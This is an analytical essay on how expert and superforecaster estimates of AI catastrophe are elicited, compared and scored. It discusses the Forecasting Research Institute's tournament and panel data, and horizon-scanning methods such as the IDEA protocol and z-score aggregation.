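The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies forecasting methods, brought specialists and superforecasters together from June to October 2022. The institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that the median expert put the chance of a catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the median superforecaster put it at 9%. A catastrophe meant the death of at least 10% of humanity within five years. For human extinction, the figures were 6% and 1%.

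These numbers cover every cause, including nuclear war and pandemics. The median estimates for extinction caused by AI were about 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters. The two sets are easy to confuse. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, at one point gave 6% and 1% from memory as the AI figures in a podcast interview (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*).

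Participants could earn money for persuading others, yet few changed their minds. Burgman's groups had gained from discussion, partly because it exposed misread questions, but misreading seems not to have been the main problem here. In a follow-up project, the institute had 22 people, about 11 from each side of the AI debate, each spend perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the subject. The worried group put the risk at 25% and the sceptics at 0.1%. Karger told Rodriguez that the groups came to understand each other's arguments but barely converged. Both thought it about 90% likely that AI would exceed human cognitive performance in nearly all economically relevant fields by 2100. Much of their disagreement was about timing, since they gave similar chances, 40% and 30%, to a broader set of very bad outcomes from AI over the next 1,000 years.

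Selection complicates the comparison between experts and superforecasters. Readers of the announcement pointed out that, according to the full report, about 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meeting, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The effective altruism movement has long treated AI as a major risk. About half of the experts also dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The experts who finished may not resemble the wider profession.

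The answer format may matter more than any of this. In an accompanying survey of the public, people who answered in odds ("1 in …") gave extinction estimates about a million times lower than people who answered in percentages. An institute employee, commenting in a personal capacity, expected a smaller effect among tournament participants, because experts had thought about the subject before and superforecasters are used to probabilities. This is reasonable, but even a hundredfold effect would be much larger than the roughly eightfold gap between 3% and 0.38%.

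Some of the tournament's short-run questions have since resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that both groups underestimated AI progress on three benchmarks: MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (exam questions across many subjects) and QuALITY (comprehension of long texts). The superforecasters made this error despite their record of accurate geopolitical forecasts. The three underestimates shouldn't be counted as separate failures, however, because anyone who underestimated the general pace of AI would probably have missed all three.

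### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The institute now also surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public repeatedly, in a project called the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* covers its ninth wave, from May and June 2026. Panelists estimated the chance that AI would directly cause the death of more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period. They did so for two scenarios: one in which AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant, and one in which it can match or surpass the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks. The median expert answered:

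| AI catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The institute describes this as roughly a fivefold increase in risk, which is right for 2050 and 2100, but the increase for 2030 is about twelvefold.

Asking about scenarios separates disagreement over how fast AI will improve from disagreement over how dangerous it would then be, which the earlier tournament had mixed together. But an overall probability also requires the chance of each scenario, and even professional survey designers can misreport what they asked about that. In an earlier report, the institute presented 23% as experts' probability of rapid progress. Panelists had actually predicted what share of the panel would, in 2030, choose the rapid scenario as the closest match to reality. According to a comment under *Introducing LEAP*, the project's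 launch announcement, the institute corrected its wording after readers objected.

The panel also provides a rough check on the Delphi results. Its median expert gave a 62% chance that by the end of 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage. The median superforecaster said 70%, so superforecasters do not always give the lower number. Both groups thought that such an event, if it happens, had a one-in-four chance of coming by 2031. For the experts, that implies about a 16% chance by 2031. Yet the Delphi experts gave 21.5% to a catastrophe from dangerous capabilities alone by 2030, with a threshold of a million deaths instead of 50. The Delphi definition included intangible harms, and perhaps gradual ones, which would account for some of the difference, and the way that study selected its experts could account for more.

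Repeated waves should eventually give panelists the feedback that Burgman considers essential. For example, panelists forecast the cybercrime losses that the FBI will report for 2026. The median expert forecast was $25 billion if AI progress is slow and $31 billion if it is rapid. The FBI will publish the total long before 2030, but nobody can be sure until 2030 whether progress was slow or rapid, and therefore which forecast to score.

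### Are the estimates too high or too low?

Experts' overconfidence is well documented. It means that an expert who answers "3%, and certainly between 1% and 6%" should give a wider range, but the truth could be on either side of 3%. Overconfidence is therefore not evidence that the alarming forecasts are exaggerated.

Admitting more uncertainty can raise an estimate. If a forecaster's best guess is 1%, but on reflection she considers 0.1%, 1% and 10% equally plausible, her overall probability is the average of the three, 3.7%. The odds experiment, however, suggests that people who answer in percentages may exaggerate very small risks. Karger accepts that forecasting researchers "don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains" and that the tournament's numbers could be too high or too low.

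The benchmark forecasts tended to underestimate AI progress. Panelists think rapid progress makes catastrophe more likely, so by their reasoning, people who underestimated progress probably also underestimated the risk. This inference depends on the assumed link between AI's abilities and catastrophe, which the benchmark results do not test.

### Whether short-run accuracy carries over

Beard and colleagues doubted that trusting whoever does best on questions that resolve soon would work for existential risk, because there was no obvious way to establish how success at short-term prediction relates to success at long-term prediction. Later evidence supports their doubt. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a different survey, in which people who expected human-level AI by 2030 scored about the same on questions about 2025 as people who expected it later.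 In the persuasion tournament, the participants most and least worried about AI largely agreed on 45 shorter-run indicators. If people with opposite views of the long run make the same short-run forecasts, the accuracy of those forecasts can't show who is right about the long run.

The follow-up project looked for short-run questions that would divide the two sides. Resolving the best of them in 2030 would, on average, close about one percentage point of the 25-point gap between the two sides.

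Extinction forecasts can't feasibly be scored directly against outcomes. Hanea and Hemming note in *Classical Meets Modern in the IDEA Protocol* that calibrating probabilities takes "hundreds of similar questions". Suppose forecasters were asked about 100 independent disasters, each with a 3% chance of happening. The probability that none happened would be 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5%, so a record with no disasters would be barely significant evidence against a 3% rate. If each had a 1% chance, none would happen 37% of the time, so the same record would not rule out a 1% rate.

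Forecasts of human extinction by 2100 can be scored on only one outcome. If humanity survives, a forecaster who put the risk of extinction at 0.38% will have given survival a 99.62% chance, and one who put it at 3% will have given survival a 97% chance. Survival would favour the first forecaster by a factor of 1.03, which is almost no evidence.

Short-term tests are still useful because failing them is more informative than passing. If a forecaster is repeatedly and confidently wrong about next year's AI systems, others have reason to discount her model of the next 75 years. Good results show that a forecaster understands the questions and can reason with probabilities, but that skill may not extend to forecasting catastrophes.

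### Whether policymakers should use the numbers

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in 2024 that probabilities of AI extinction are too unreliable to inform policy. In their view, a trustworthy probability needs either a record of similar events or a well-tested theory of how the event comes about, and AI extinction has neither. They argued that this leaves only personal judgement, which looks more rigorous than it is when expressed as a number. They also argued that a good forecasting record is little help, because a forecaster can be badly wrong about rare events and still score well. The arithmetic above supports this last point.

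Though not replying to them directly, Karger has made a general case for publishing such forecasts. He told Rodriguez that officials who debate AI risk already assume it is large enough to matter, usually without saying how large. Publishing estimates makes that assumption explicit, so others can explain why they think the risk is higher or lower. He compares published estimates to the surveys of inflation expectations that economists have run since the 1960s. The comparison only partly fits, because economists learn within months whether an inflation forecast was right.

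Karger's argument justifies collecting the numbers as a record of what informed people believe and how their beliefs change, but the objection to treating them as measurements of the risk still stands. How much that objection matters depends on the policy. Requiring developers to report serious incidents is a small enough burden to make sense whether the chance of extinction is 0.38% or 3%. If a burdensome restriction is worthwhile only at the higher figure, its supporters need evidence about how AI could cause extinction, because the forecasters' track records can't show which figure is closer to the truth.

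## Using the protocol to scan for emerging AI risks

Surveys and tournaments quantify dangers that someone has already thought to ask about. Horizon scanning is a systematic search for threats and opportunities that few people have noticed yet. A forecaster might estimate the probability of a major AI-assisted cyberattack by 2030, whereas a scanning panel looks through dozens of possible developments and picks those that deserve attention. Panelists usually judge an issue's plausibility, novelty and potential impact together, so its score is not a probability.

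A low score doesn't mean a low risk either. A panel can consider a danger likely and terrible and still leave it off the list because everyone already knows about it. Loss of human control over AI would probably score low on novelty with any panel of AI specialists today.

### Burgman's work on surveillance

*Scanning Horizons in Research, Policy and Practice*, a chapter by Wintle, Kennicutt and Sutherland in Beard and Hobson's *An Anthology of Global Risk* (2024), distinguishes exploratory scanning, which looks for the first signs of new issues, from issue-centred scanning, which looks for further signs of known issues. Burgman's documented work is closer to issue-centred scanning and relies on software as well as people.

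*Using internet intelligence to manage biosecurity risks* (Lyon, Grossel and colleagues, 2013), which Burgman co-wrote, describes a website called AquaticHealth.net. Every hour, the site searched news, blogs and Twitter for signs of disease in fish and shellfish. It collected 100 to 150 items a day, of which its users thought 5 to 10 worth publishing. In August 2010 it picked up a report of a herpes virus outbreak at a British oyster farm that had installed used equipment from France. Farmers who had lost their stock to disease could easily sell their equipment online, and this route of infection had received little attention. Within weeks, Australia introduced measures to decontaminate all such equipment on arrival. The report had first appeared on ProMED, an email list with human moderators, so the website contributed by bringing it to the right people.

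*Biosecurity intelligence*, a page from CEBRA, the Melbourne centre that Burgman directed, lists him as chief investigator on two projects, from 2014 and 2015, on IBIS, a broader system of the same kind. The page also quotes Geoff Grossel, an Australian official, who credits IBIS with cutting the world animal health body's scanning effort by 90% and raising its early detection of outbreaks by 20%. Grossel co-wrote the 2013 paper, so these figures need an independent check.

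The centre also sponsored horizon-scanning workshops, but an external expert ran them. Other researchers used the IDEA protocol to carry out the bioengineering and military AI scans described below.

### From estimates to rankings

In 2017, Bonnie Wintle, one of Burgman's collaborators, led a bioengineering scan in which 27 participants from Britain and the United States listed 20 issues. *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020*, by Kemp, Adam and colleagues, repeated the exercise with 38 participants from six continents. Several of them worked at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk.

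The organisers write the questions in an ordinary IDEA exercise, but here the participants proposed the issues. After the organisers merged duplicates, 83 issues remained. Each participant privately scored every issue from 0 to 1,000, with no ties. At a workshop, 25 people then discussed the top 41 issues for about ten minutes each. The person who had proposed an issue stayed silent until three others had spoken. Everyone then scored the issues again, and the top 20 formed the final list.

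Kemp and colleagues considered asking for uncertainty estimates but decided against it, partly because experts judge their own uncertainty poorly. The protocol's four-step format is designed to reduce that problem, but it would have helped little here because a suitability score has no true value for an interval to capture.

The ranking changed a great deal after discussion. Eleven of the final 20 issues, including four of the top five, had been outside the top 20 in the first round. Kemp and colleagues took this as a sign that deliberation was effective, but it only shows that the scores changed, whereas researchers in Burgman's experiments could check whether revised answers were closer to the truth. Thirteen of the original 38 scorers missed the workshop, so part of the change may reflect who attended.

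The organisers had also secretly asked two participants to propose more speculative issues, and two others to argue against the prevailing view at the workshop. Four of the nine speculative issues made the final list, compared with 20 of the 83 issues overall. Kemp and colleagues called the speculative issues disproportionately successful, but nine issues drawn at random would include four or more from the final list about 14% of the time. The final list was also not very novel, since on average 69% of participants had already heard of each issue on it.

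### The military AI scan

*Horizon Scan of Emerging Issues at the Intersection of National Security* (Hereth, de Boisboissel and colleagues, 2025) applied the same procedure to militaries' use of AI to enhance human performance, for example through brain implants that connect soldiers to drones. The organisers recruited 33 people from eight countries, partly by asking participants to suggest others. After some of the participants' proposals were merged, the list had 62 issues. Everyone scored each issue from 0 to 1,000, giving no two the same score.

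People use such a scale differently, so the organisers converted each score to a z-score:

*z* = (score − that participant's average score) / that participant's standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how widely a person's scores spread. Suppose two experts score three issues:

| Issue | Expert A | Expert B | Average score | A's *z* | B's *z* | Average *z* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
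| Hackable brain implants | 900 | 500 | 700 | 1.22 | −1.22 | 0 |
| AI in war games | 500 | 540 | 520 | 0 | 1.22 | 0.61 |
| AI in recruitment | 100 | 520 | 310 | −1.22 | 0 | −0.61 |

Expert A's scores have a mean of 500 and a standard deviation of about 327, while Expert B's have a mean of 520 and a standard deviation of about 16. Brain implants rank first on raw scores because A uses almost the whole scale. Converting to z-scores gives both experts equal influence, which puts war games first. This is fair if B is merely cautious with numbers, but if B really thinks the three issues are almost equally suitable, the conversion treats a faint preference as a strong one.

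Z-scores only partly prevent outliers from strongly influencing the result, although Hereth and colleagues say they do prevent this. A participant who spreads 62 scores evenly across the scale gives their favourite issue a z-score of about 1.7. One who scores their favourite 1,000 and the other issues 1 to 61 gives it about 7.7, over four times the influence. Averaging participants' rankings instead would prevent this.

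Next, the organisers assigned at least two "cynics" to research each shortlisted issue. No cynic was assigned an issue they had proposed, so at least three people, including the proposer, knew each subject in depth. Twenty participants met in Boston in June 2022, discussed the issues, voted on whether any were duplicates and scored them again. The published list has 12 issues, grouped by whether they would matter most within five years, in five to ten years, or later.

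The paper gives the number of issues that reached the workshop as 20 in its introduction but 12 in its methods section. If it was 12, the second round of scoring could not have removed any, and because the published issues are unranked, that round had no visible effect on the list. *Reporting Horizon Scanning Studies*, a 2026 paper on health technology, states that horizon scanning has no standard reporting guidance, so readers of other scans may face similar problems.

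### How the scan measures up

Participants scored privately, discussed openly and then scored privately again, which follows Burgman's practice. The discussion seems to have been useful, since participants arrived assuming that AI would only advise human decision-makers, and some relaxed that assumption for uses such as logistics. But Hereth and colleagues don't describe any test questions, so there is no evidence of which participants, if any, were good at spotting what would matter.

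Of the 33 participants, 26 came from the humanities and social sciences. This probably helped the panel notice problems that engineers might overlook, such as whether soldiers can freely refuse an implant and what they lose when the military removes it. But it also weakened the panel's judgement about which technologies will work, and when. Hereth and colleagues accept that their time frames may be inaccurate and that agreement among such a varied group may not mean its judgements are accurate. According to *Trouble on the horizon*, a paper on anticipating biological invasions, panels without broad expertise may detect change only in familiar fields and miss outlier events.

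The organisers also asked participants not to propose broad topics such as artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people across most intellectual work). The Applied Ecologist's *Conservation issues on the horizon* (2019) supports this approach, reporting that specific issues, such as invasive lionfish colonising the Atlantic, tend to succeed, while vague ones are familiar and hard to act on. A military can write a policy on removing brain implants more easily than one on artificial general intelligence.

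Excluding general intelligence is a serious limitation for catastrophic risk, though, because general abilities could make many narrow dangers worse at once, and a panel that considers each application separately may miss this. Participants discussed general intelligence anyway because they thought the timing of some technologies depended partly on it, so they were relying on a forecast that nobody had asked them to make. The risks on the list are also far from catastrophic. In the scenario of hacked brain implants, for example, hundreds or thousands of people are harmed.

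The paper appeared in December 2025, three and a half years after the workshop. ChatGPT came out five months after the workshop. For the issues expected to matter within five years, 70% of that period had passed before the list was published. The paper includes newer research added during the delay, but it doesn't report any rescoring of the issues.

Scans need not take this long, as conservation scientists publish one every year. In *A horizon scan of biological conservation issues for 2026*, 26 panelists cut 96 issues to 15 (Sutherland, Butchart and colleagues, 2026). The Applied Ecologist reported in 2019 that the annual budget was £9,000, so even a small organisation might be able to afford an AI version.

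### Scoring a scan afterwards

Both scan papers support their method with the experiment in which IDEA performed well against prediction markets, and with a long-running Delphi study that was accurate on 14 of 18 developments in healthcare. Neither these results nor evidence on calibration can be applied to a ranked list, because a suitability score of 800 out of 1,000 does not mean an 80% chance that the issue will materialise. The score is not necessarily wrong if the issue never does, since the participant who gave it may have thought the issue unlikely but new and potentially very harmful.

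Organisers can still score a scan by counting hits (listed issues that became important), false alarms (listed issues that did not) and misses (important issues that the list left out). They should define "important" in advance, and the judges should not know which candidates made the list. Suppose that in 2032 judges find that 20 of the military scan's 62 candidates have become important, including 8 of the 12 on the final list. The scan would then have 8 hits, 4 false alarms and 12 misses. Two-thirds of the listed issues would have become important, against 24% of the 50 rejected ones, which would be good evidence that the panel could identify the issues more likely to become important.

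Those 12 misses include only issues that somebody proposed. To find the issues nobody proposed, other judges would have to list the most important developments of the decade without looking at the scan. False alarms are also hard to identify, since a warning that leads a government to prevent the harm will look like one.

The fullest retrospective check so far covers the first global conservation scan, from 2009. *Ten years on* (Sutherland, Fleishman and colleagues, 2019) reviewed the research on the scan's 15 topics, counted mentions in journals and the news, and scored how far each topic's importance had changed. Wintle, Kennicutt and Sutherland summarise the results: five topics had clearly grown, six had developed moderately, one had had little effect and three had not emerged. The success rate is 33% or 73%, depending on whether moderate development counts. The reviewers had helped to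 run the original scan. The summary also doesn't compare these topics with the issues the panel rejected, so it is unclear whether the panel did better than a random draw from its long list.

There is better evidence that the scan caught issues early. It picked out microplastic pollution before this became a mainstream concern. In a 2010 survey of conservation organisations, 77% had still not heard of it.

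Kemp and colleagues mention several issues from the 2017 bioengineering scan that later became prominent, including human genome editing, but they say a full assessment would need its own article. The panel was right about adaptable "platform" technologies for fighting pandemics but wrong about the timing. It had put them in the group that would matter most after more than ten years, and developers were testing COVID-19 vaccines built on such platforms three years after the scan.

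### Setting warning signs in advance

Another approach is to decide beforehand which events should trigger action. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) discusses the "if-then commitments" that some AI developers have adopted. If a model crosses a defined threshold of dangerous ability, the developer must take specified safety measures. Nobody needs to predict when that will happen. But thresholds differ substantially between developers, and outsiders have no reliable way to confirm that a model has crossed one.

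Mengesha and colleagues propose that governments prepare in a similar way, by working out what capabilities they would need in many different AI crises and revisiting the plan whenever events pass agreed signposts. To avoid relying on whatever scenarios come to mind, they set three either-or questions, such as whether the harm is intended, for each of four threats (loss of control, concentration of power, and AI-enabled biological and cyber attacks). For each threat, they look for a scenario that fits each of the eight combinations of answers, and choose the most severe if several fit. This suits catastrophic risk better than searching for novelty, because familiar dangers stay on the list.

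In their small pilot, Mengesha and colleagues did the ratings themselves and covered only 13 of 65 government capabilities, each at most twice. In most versions of the analysis, the ability to mobilise institutions and to act jointly with other countries ranked near the top, but the team treats this ranking as tentative.

A panel that scans for emerging risks could also name an observable warning sign for a risk it lists. For hackable brain implants, the sign might be a regulator confirming that someone has remotely altered a soldier's implant. Experts could then use the standard IDEA protocol to estimate the chance of that event within three years, and the forecast could later be checked against what happened.

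Software like AquaticHealth.net could search for the signs between workshops. It would miss some, since Wintle, Kennicutt and Sutherland point out that automated searches work only if someone has posted the information and the search uses the right keywords. Reports of AI-assisted crime often reach the news, but the first evidence that a new model has a dangerous ability may exist only inside the company that built it, where a public search cannot find it.
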